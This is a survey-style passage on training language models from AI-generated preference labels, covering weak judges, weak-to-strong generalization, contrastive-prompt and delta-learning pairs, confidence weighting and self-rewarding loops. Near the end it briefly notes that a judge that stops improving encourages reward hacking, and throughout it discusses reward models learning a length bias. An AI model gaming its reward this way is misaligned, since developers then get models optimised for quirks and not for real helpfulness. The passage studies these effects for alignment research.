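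The judge's quality should also matter more on harder tasks. A judge can check a summary against the post in its prompt, but many helpfulness judgements depend on facts or calculations that the prompt doesn't contain. If the judge can only guess, as many did on JudgeBench, the reward model learns to score right and wrong answers almost the same, so the policy is optimised mostly for length, tone and any quirks the reward model started with.

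### Better labels or better responses

Better responses in the training data can also improve an assistant, whatever the quality of the labels. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue that this explains most of the improvement open-source developers had credited to RLAIF. Those developers usually fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then had the stronger GPT-4 label the preferences. The researchers asked what would happen if the judge also wrote the fine-tuning answers, a role they call the teacher.

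The experiments used prompts from ShareGPT and pretrained models from several families. In the RLAIF version, 10% of the prompts were used for SFT and the other 90% for preference training with DPO. GPT-4 or Claude judged each pair, which had one response from the teacher model and one from the fine-tuned model. In the simpler version, the pretrained models were only trained to imitate the judge's own answers to all the prompts.

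With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, preference training usually raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than ten percentage points. But imitating GPT-4's answers worked at least as well for every pretrained model tested, and the result with Claude was similar. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, preference training added little or nothing to supervised fine-tuning.

To show how this could happen, Sharma and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 possible actions. A strong teacher mostly chose actions around the 80th percentile of quality, and a weak student mostly around the 40th. One policy imitated 500,000 of the teacher's actions. Another learned from 500,000 pairs of the student's actions, labelled according to the true reward. The imitating policy did better because the student's pairs, though perfectly labelled, contained too few good actions to reinforce.

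The pretrained model also had a large effect. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% after training on preferences between its own responses and 68.5% after training on preferences between Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own responses and 47.6% with Mistral's. Switching the model being trained changed the win rate by 23.5 points, compared with 2.6 points for switching the source of the responses.

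Sharma and colleagues used the same model to write or label the training data and to grade the result. They chose this setup because it should favour RLAIF, but it weakens the evaluation. GPT-4 may also give higher grades to a model that sounds like it after imitating its answers, as later research on preference leakage suggests.

The critique applies most to developers who buy labels from a stronger model, since they could ask that model for answers instead. Sharma and colleagues didn't test a weak judge. Their explanation must also be incomplete, because Lee and colleagues improved a policy using its own starting checkpoint as the judge, with no stronger model to imitate. The training methods may account for the difference. Lee and colleagues' policy kept generating new responses and receiving scores for them, whereas DPO used a fixed set of pairs.

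### Data that suits a reward model may not suit a policy

Melikidze and colleagues give further evidence that the responses in a pair matter, and that a reward model's test score can be a poor guide to the policy. They collected answers to UltraFeedback prompts from 30 open models and tried several rules for choosing two answers per prompt. On each resulting dataset they trained a reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, and separately trained a policy with DPO. Both started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. The gains over that model, in percentage points, were:

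| How the pairs were chosen | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which answer is better (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 answers, according to the judge | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Likely best and likely worst, from sampled reward estimates (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
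| Answers from a large and a small Qwen model, with no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

The same data can be good for training a policy and bad for training a reward model, or the reverse. The Qwen pairs gave the best policy and by far the worst reward model. The InfoMax pairs gave a good reward model, but their policy hardly improved. These reward models weren't used to train the policies, so the table doesn't show that a better reward model produces a worse assistant. The remaining three methods of choosing answers by quality did well on both, so the two scores don't generally move in opposite directions.

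Melikidze and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to a lack of variety in the response pairs. Because the same two models wrote every pair, a reward model could learn to recognize which model wrote an answer, which wouldn't help much on RewardBench 2. The policy's lead also came mostly from AlpacaEval 2, and it shrank when two alternatives were used in place of DPO.

Changing how the pairs were chosen moved the policy's benchmark average by up to 12 points, whereas switching among five strong judges in the Tülu 3 experiment moved a different benchmark average by only 0.7. Pairs with a wide quality gap are also easier to label correctly, which helps a developer whose judge is imperfect. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen with DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better policies than training on 60,000 random ones.

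Lee and colleagues' two summary policies are better evidence about reward models, because each policy learned from the reward model being evaluated. The less accurate reward model led to the better policy. This is only one comparison, but together with the harmlessness result it is a reason not to rely on reward-model accuracy as a substitute for testing the assistant.

### When the student is stronger than the judge

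A self-aligned judge has about the same ability as the policy it trains. Developers may also want a weak judge to label data for a stronger model, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI. They fine-tuned small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained larger pretrained models on the results. To measure success, they used the performance gap recovered:

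$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{weak model's score}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak model's score}}$$

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the student 63% and the ceiling is 75%, the student has recovered 20% of the gap.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it recovered about half of the gap on language tasks such as sentiment and inference. An extra loss that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues found recovery "particularly poor" for reward models trained on ChatGPT preference data, and according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Weak to strong generalization*, the confidence method still didn't work on this data. Preferences therefore seem harder to learn from a weak supervisor than many other judgements.

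These experiments did not train a policy, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a policy may lose less from weak labels than a reward model does. By the same formula, the reward model trained on their small judge's labels recovered about 22% of the gap between that judge and a reward model trained on human labels. The resulting policy had a 68% win rate against the SFT policy, compared with 73% for the human-labelled policy, so it kept 18 of the 23 points above an even split, or about 78%. The comparison is only suggestive because the two percentages have different baselines and the small judge was no weaker than its student.

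*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) explains how a student model can become more accurate than the judge that labels its training data. For regression, where models predict a number, the paper proves that the student's true error is lower than the judge's by at least the amount of their disagreement. If the judge's average squared error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The disagreement consists of mistakes that the student didn't copy. The student doesn't gain this benefit when it can easily copy the judge's mistakes, and a reward model can very easily copy a preference for longer responses.

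The guarantee depends on assumptions about what the student can represent. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, show what can happen without them. If r\* is the true reward, r_w the judge's estimate and r_s the student's, then

$$\mathbb{E}(r^*-r_s)^2=\mathbb{E}(r^*-r_w)^2-\mathbb{E}(r_s-r_w)^2-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r^*-r_s)(r_s-r_w)\big]$$

The last term determines whether disagreement helps. Disagreement lowers the student's error when the student moves from the judge's estimate towards the truth without overshooting, and raises it when the student moves away from the truth. With the same values of 0.10 and 0.04, the student's error could be as high as 0.27.

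Osooli and colleagues then compared judges trained by SFT with judges trained by RLHF. Both kinds learned from the same human preference data, with the SFT judges imitating only the preferred responses. The judges labelled new pairs, and a stronger student learned from the labels, either by RLAIF or by imitating the responses that the judge chose. The researchers counted the student's errors on human-labelled test pairs and measured how many were "blind-spot" errors, in which the student was confidently wrong while the judge was unsure:

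| Judge and student training | Blind-spot share of errors, Anthropic data | Blind-spot share of errors, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| SFT judge, SFT student | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT judge, RLAIF student | 16.2% | 1.9% |
| RLHF judge, SFT student | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| RLHF judge, RLAIF student | 7.3% | 45.7% |

For students trained by RLAIF, the RLHF judge led to a smaller share of these errors on the Anthropic data and a far larger share on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. Neither kind of judge was consistently safer. The percentages don't give the total number of errors, so a student with a high share could still make fewer errors overall.

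The best warning sign was a wide spread in the student's confidence, which had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of blind-spot errors. That figure comes from only eight combinations of training method and dataset, all using Llama models and mostly about harmlessness. Osooli and colleagues call the evidence exploratory, and they haven't tested whether reducing the spread would prevent the errors.

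## Getting better labels without a stronger judge

Developers who can't use a stronger judge can still get better labels by building pairs in which one response is probably better because of how a model produced it, relying mostly on the labels a weak judge is confident about, or training the judge to compare responses. These approaches reduce random errors more reliably than consistent ones, and some can introduce a preference for longer responses.

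### Ranking responses by the model that wrote them

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, replaced the judge with an assumption: a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt usually writes a better response. Their method, ALMoST, used pretrained LLaMA models in five set-ups, listed here from supposedly best to worst:

1. 30 billion parameters, with three detailed example conversations
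2. 30 billion parameters, with five standard examples
3. 13 billion parameters, with three standard examples
4. 7 billion parameters, with three standard examples
5. 7 billion parameters, with one standard example

Each set-up answered the same prompts, about 10,000 in all, and the set-ups' order in the list decided which response won. The researchers knew that this order would often be wrong, so they discarded responses with phrases such as "I don't know" and most pairs with a very short winner. They then kept only the pairs where a second reward model agreed with this order. That model was trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a site where users vote on answers. This left 13,687 of at most 100,000 possible pairs.

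On Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, the accuracies of the resulting reward models, in per cent, were:

| Training data or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer response | 59.4 |
| Stack Exchange pairs only | 63.7 |
| ALMoST pairs | 65.2 |
| ALMoST pairs, without the Stack Exchange filter | 63.3 |
| ALMoST pairs, without the phrase and length filter | 55.5 |
| 11,738 human comparisons | 65.2 |
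| 43,835 human comparisons | 71.8 |

Labelling pairs by a rule about model size and prompts therefore worked as well as using nearly 12,000 human comparisons, although those comparisons covered only single-turn conversations. The method still used human preferences, because Stack Exchange votes helped filter the pairs. Training on those votes alone gave an accuracy only 1.5 points lower.

Without the phrase and length filter, the reward model did worse than a rule that always picks the longer response, which scored 59.4%. That score also qualifies Mukherjee and Sitaram's earlier finding that length doesn't predict human choices on Anthropic's data. Their result combined helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, and people may well prefer longer responses for helpfulness and shorter ones for harmlessness. If so, a judge that falls back on length would gain some accuracy on helpfulness pairs without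 assessing what the responses say.

Kim and colleagues checked their assumption by having GPT-4 compare each set-up 160 times with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. The first set-up won 77 comparisons and the second won 39. The last three won 17, 12 and 12, so their order was almost arbitrary by this measure. A 7-billion-parameter model given the detailed examples won 52, more than the 30-billion-parameter model given standard examples, so size is a reasonable guide only when the prompts are equally good.

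### Asking one model for a good and a bad response

A developer with only one model can change the prompt instead. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a pretrained model continue each conversation twice. Just before the reply, one prompt described the assistant as "giving a helpful response" and the other as "giving an unhelpful response". They automatically labelled the reply from the "helpful" prompt as the better one. They kept the two prompts nearly identical so that the replies would differ as little as possible except in helpfulness.

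They compared this method with ordinary RLAIF, in which the same pretrained model wrote both responses from one prompt and then judged them. They ran both methods with LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B generating the data, but always trained LLaMA-7B as the policy. The helpfulness results were:

| Measure | 7B judge | 7B contrasting prompts | 30B judge | 30B contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy, according to a separate reward model | 56% | 68% | 66% | 74% |
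| Accuracy of the trained reward model on human choices | 60.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| Human rating of the policy (each pair of ratings adds up to 9) | 3.12 | 5.88 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
| Share of comparisons the policy won, according to GPT-4 | 14.6% | 85.4% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Average length of the policy's responses, in tokens | 35 | 118 | 85 | 108 |

The separate reward model learned from human preferences but makes its own mistakes, so the label accuracies are approximate. At 7 billion parameters, contrasting prompts were clearly better. The claim about weak judges holds strongly here, since the judge's labels were only six points better than guessing.

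In another test, Yang and colleagues kept the contrasting responses but had the judge relabel them. At the 7B scale, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels 86.3% of the time. A small model is apparently more reliable at writing an unhelpful response on request than at recognizing one. At the 30B scale, the policy trained on the judge's labels won 52.7% of the time. The advantage of contrasting prompts also shrank at the 7B scale when a fifth of each dataset came from human comparisons. GPT-4 then preferred the policy trained with them only 55.8% of the time.

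Length complicates the 7B result, because the policy trained with contrasting prompts wrote responses more than three times as long. A model asked to be unhelpful may well write something short, and a reward model could then learn to reward length. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects that the supposedly good response isn't always better, because models misunderstand instructions and their output is partly random. Its method adds a score, from the same model, for how much better the response is.

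### What easy pairs leave out

At the 30B scale, labels from contrasting prompts were eight points more accurate than the judge's, but the reward model gained only half a point. The two sets of labels covered different pairs, and a correct label on an easy pair may not help a model much with close pairs.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simple model. Response quality varies around an average set by the prompt, with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge scores each response with an error that has the same standard deviation. When both responses answer the same prompt, the judge labels 75% of pairs correctly. On hard pairs, whose qualities differ by at most 0.2, it labels only 52.8% correctly.

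Suppose now that contrasting prompts move the two averages apart by d. The share of correct labels becomes

$$P(\text{label is correct})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. With d = 3, about 98% of labels are correct, including 57.4% of those on hard pairs. But hard pairs then make up only about 1% of the data, compared with 11% when both responses come from one prompt.

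The measured label accuracy of 74% corresponds to a much smaller separation, about 0.9. Hard pairs would still make up about 9% of the data, but only about 52% of their labels would be correct. In this model, labels on hard pairs are little better than chance when the contrast is weak, and a strong contrast removes most of those pairs.

A policy trained with contrasting prompts may also fail to learn distinctions that the words "helpful" and "unhelpful" don't produce in the responses. In one published example of directions to the Gershwin Theatre in New York, the policy trained on the 30B judge's labels gave the correct address, 222 West 51st Street, but the policy trained with contrasting prompts at the 30B scale gave 222 West 45th Street. One example is little evidence of average performance, but factual accuracy is a plausible weakness because a response can be unhelpful without stating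 anything false.

### Pairing a weak response with a weaker one

Delta learning, which Melikidze and colleagues compared with other ways of choosing pairs, also relies on model size. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether the better response in a pair needs to be good at all. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, paired responses from two small models, and always labelled the larger model's response as the winner. The average scores on 11 benchmarks after training with DPO were:

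| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over Llama 3.2 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, with GPT-4o choosing the winner | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, with stronger responses and GPT-4o as the judge | 63.0 |

The best pairs matched the Tülu 3 data without a judge or any response from a model larger than 3 billion parameters. The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of those pairs. Switching to GPT-4o's labels didn't raise the average score, but it raised the TruthfulQA score from 57.7 to 62.4, so a strong judge may still help where fluent responses contain false claims.

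Imitation can't explain these gains, since the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was more than 11 points worse than the model it helped to improve. Geng and colleagues showed how preference training can go beyond its examples by training a model on the number of bold section headings in a response. The model originally wrote 5.9 headings on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, and in some responses nearly every word became a heading.

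In that experiment, DPO also kept increasing the feature that distinguished the winning responses, far beyond its level in any example in the data. This is a danger because, if a larger model's responses are also longer or more confident, training can exaggerate those qualities along with the useful ones.

Geng and colleagues analyse the method mathematically for a simple classifier, where each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model and the correct classifier, so that 1 means always right and 0 means guessing. The subscripts c, r and 0 stand for the model whose answers win, the model whose answers lose, and the student. Each model also has an error component e, the part of its direction unrelated to the correct answer. The student can improve if

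$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal. With α values of 0.3 and 0.15 for the teachers and 0.7 for the student, the teachers are right about 60% and 55% of the time and the student about 75%, yet the signal is still positive, at about 0.08. The right side measures how far the student's errors line up with the *difference* between the teachers' errors, so errors that both teachers share equally cancel out. Unrelated errors hardly line up in a space with many dimensions, so the condition usually holds. But the errors would line up if the student had a bias towards long answers and the larger teacher had the same bias more strongly than the smaller one.

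Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The student got worse in two pairings, where it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model. The researchers suspect that DPO lowered the probability of both responses in each pair, which hurt the student because both were much better than what it could write.

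Geng and colleagues also report success with SimPO, a method related to DPO, so delta learning may depend less on DPO than Melikidze and colleagues' results suggest. But a developer who needs a reward model for reinforcement learning should still be wary of delta pairs, because they produced a poor one in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments.

### Taking the best and worst of many responses

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, still used a model as the judge but had it label easier pairs. They trained a preference model on half of a human dataset and sampled 64 responses to each new prompt from an SFT policy. The preference model then picked the best and worst responses as the winner and loser of a new training pair. They trained the final reward model on equal numbers of human and synthetic pairs.

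If the preference model's probabilities are never more than ε away from the true ones, the label is provably correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as the number of responses grows. With ε = 0.1, at least 80% of labels would be right. The guarantee is only useful if the model is fairly accurate on *every* possible pair, and SALMON's self-aligned judge was not accurate when a response praised itself.

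In the simple model of quality and error, a judge that is right on 75% of random pairs would be right on more than 99% of pairs made from the responses it scores highest and lowest out of 64. Half of the average score gap between those two responses would still come from the judge's error. If that error is a bias toward longer responses, the winner will usually be both better and longer, so the reward model could learn to reward length even though the labels are almost perfectly accurate.

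West-of-N raised reward-model accuracy by up to about 2.3% and also improved the policies. Pace and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the human data raises accuracy by about 1%. The gains from West-of-N were larger when the original preference model was better, so the method is most useful to developers who already have a good judge. It can start from synthetic preferences, but it always needs some earlier source of labels.

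### Weighting labels by the judge's confidence

A developer may have a fixed set of responses and no way to make easier pairs. In March 2026, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tried giving less weight to the pairs on which a small judge was unsure:

1. Train a small reward model on 30% of a human preference dataset, to serve as the judge.
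2. Use it to label the remaining 70%.
3. Train a larger policy on those labels, multiplying the loss on each pair by the judge's confidence.

If the judge scores the winner s⁺ and the loser s⁻, its confidence is

$$C=2\,\sigma(s^{+}-s^{-})-1$$

A pair with a score gap of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.10, and a pair with a gap of 2 gets 0.76. Confident labels therefore count several times as much as doubtful ones, but the method keeps every pair.

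Weighting the loss by C = 2p − 1, where p is the judge's probability for the winner, is close to using soft labels. Let Δ be the policy's preference for the winner. The slope of the soft-label loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p, and the slope of the weighted loss is −(2p − 1)(1 − σ(Δ)). Both equal ½ − p at the start of DPO, when Δ = 0. Later, the soft-label loss stops increasing Δ once σ(Δ) reaches p, but the weighted loss keeps increasing it.

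These judges were trained on human comparisons (about 10,000 for helpfulness), so they don't represent judges with only SFT or self-alignment. On held-out human labels, their accuracy on helpfulness rose only from 63.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64.7% at 1.5 billion, 65.3% at 3 billion and 67.2% at 7 billion. On summaries, it rose from 60.7% to 62.9%. Lee and colleagues' prompted judges differed in accuracy by 15 points on summaries, so size may matter much less once a judge has been trained on comparisons.

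The method of training on the human data mattered more than the small model's size. Afzali and colleagues also trained the small models with DPO and compared the probabilities they gave to the two responses. Those models chose the more helpful response only 54.1% and 55.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% and 63.1% for models trained to give a score. Preference training that makes a model a better assistant evidently doesn't guarantee that its probabilities will reliably identify the more helpful response.

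To evaluate the policies, the researchers measured how often a strong reward model preferred a policy's response to that of the SFT model. On helpfulness, the percentages were:

| Labels used to train the policy | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| All of the small judge's labels | 66.8 | 52.3 |
| The judge's most confident 30% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| All of the judge's labels, weighted by confidence | 72.7 | 70.8 |
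| Human labels on the full dataset | 70.2 | 58.5 |

Keeping only confident labels helped both policies, and weighting labels by confidence helped more. Weighting also avoids the choice of a cut-off, which is useful because the best cut-off varied between datasets. Across the main experiments, confidence weighting beat both unweighted labels and human labels by about five points on average.

Several details make that average less convincing. Each result comes from a single run. The policies trained on human labels started from an SFT model fine-tuned on the responses people chose, while the others started from one fine-tuned on the judge's choices. If each policy was compared with its own starting model, as the researchers' description suggests, a weaker starting model would have been easier to beat. The paper also reports two different scores for what seems to be the same experiment with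 human labels on the combined helpful and harmless data: 71.5 and 64.4 for OPT-1.3B, and 71.1 and 61.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. Both differences are larger than the average gain.

The gain was also smaller for large policies. With Qwen2.5-14B on the combined data, weighting reduced the score slightly, from 81.4 to 80.6.

Weighting labels by a judge's confidence is useful when the judge is unsure about the pairs it gets wrong. A judge that consistently prefers longer responses will be most confident when one response is much longer, so weighting would strengthen that preference. Weighting also wouldn't help much with a chat model that explains itself before giving a verdict, because it is nearly certain of its verdicts.

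### Teaching a model to judge

The easiest way to improve the judge itself is to give it a written rubric listing what a good response should contain. A rubric works best when the judge has the necessary information but applies the wrong standard. That may be why written rules helped GPT-4 on Zeng and colleagues' misleading pairs, while detailed instructions hardly helped PaLM 2 L on ordinary helpfulness pairs. A judge can use a checklist to confirm that a bread recipe gives an oven temperature, but without information about baking it still can't tell whether the temperature is right.

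Training can go further if the developer has examples of correct judgements. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) describes a way to produce them without human labels:

1. Select a varied and challenging set of user instructions.
2. Build a pair of responses to each one in such a way that the better response is known.
3. Have the current model judge each pair several times, writing out its reasoning.
4. Train the model on judgements that picked the known winner, then repeat the process with the improved model.

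As the model improves, it produces correct judgements for more pairs, so the training set grows and includes harder ones. The known winners also let the model learn from something other than its own judgements. But they are only as reliable as the method used to build the pairs, and a judge trained on easy contrasts may not learn to compare responses that are close in quality.

Checking only the verdict also lets bad reasoning into the training data. A judge that guesses at random between two responses has a 97% chance of picking the winner at least once in five attempts, and its explanation for that lucky guess could become a training example. The experiment began with an instruct model, which was already preference-trained, so it doesn't show that an SFT or self-aligned judge could improve itself this way.

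*Self-Rewarding Language Models* starts with the pretrained Llama 2 70B. The researchers first fine-tuned it on example responses and example judgements. The model then wrote several responses to each new prompt and scored them, and the researchers trained it with DPO on preference pairs built from those scores. The improved model labelled the data for the next round. Because the model being trained is also the judge, better judging in one round should produce better labels in the next.

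### Whether the gains last

Later experiments found that this cycle can stop working quickly. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the original method trains the responses but neglects the judging, and a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the labels and encourages reward hacking. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the researchers added a third role, in which the model compares its own judgements and learns from the better ones. They measured how often each version agreed with human choices on Open Assistant data:

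| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 61.5% | 63.0% |

Both judges performed best in the second round. Training the judging directly produced a higher peak but didn't prevent the later decline. On a separate two-turn test, the self-rewarding assistant's score rose from 7.91 to 8.03 over the four rounds, and the meta-rewarding assistant's rose from 7.99 to 8.29, with a peak of 8.34 in the third. An assistant can therefore keep improving for a while after its judging has started to get worse, which makes the decline easy to miss.

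The assistant's own results can fall too. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tested two models trained over three rounds with a language model as the judge. Over the three rounds, the Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 went from 20.3% to 21.8% and then to 16.9%, while Zephyr's fell from 15.4% to 14.1% and then to 14.0%. The paper's own method, which takes rewards from a DPO-trained model's probabilities, also did worse in the third round. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts each round contributed to the decline, and that new prompts might reduce it.

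One mechanism for such a decline is easiest to see when a model's reward is the log-probability it gives to its own response. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a training loop of this kind, in which each round moves probability towards responses that are already likely under the current model. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and each round doubles the log-odds between them. The first answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This helps if the first answer is correct, but if it is a common misconception, the model becomes almost certain of it in three rounds without receiving any new information.

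Written judgements can differ from a model's initial preference, so self-rewarding judges may not follow this pattern exactly. They still have no independent source of facts, and an error that affects both the responses and the judgements will tend to survive each round. A developer can detect the decline by testing the judge after each round on human choices kept out of the training data. In the meta-rewarding experiment, such a test would have supported stopping the judge's training after the second of four rounds.
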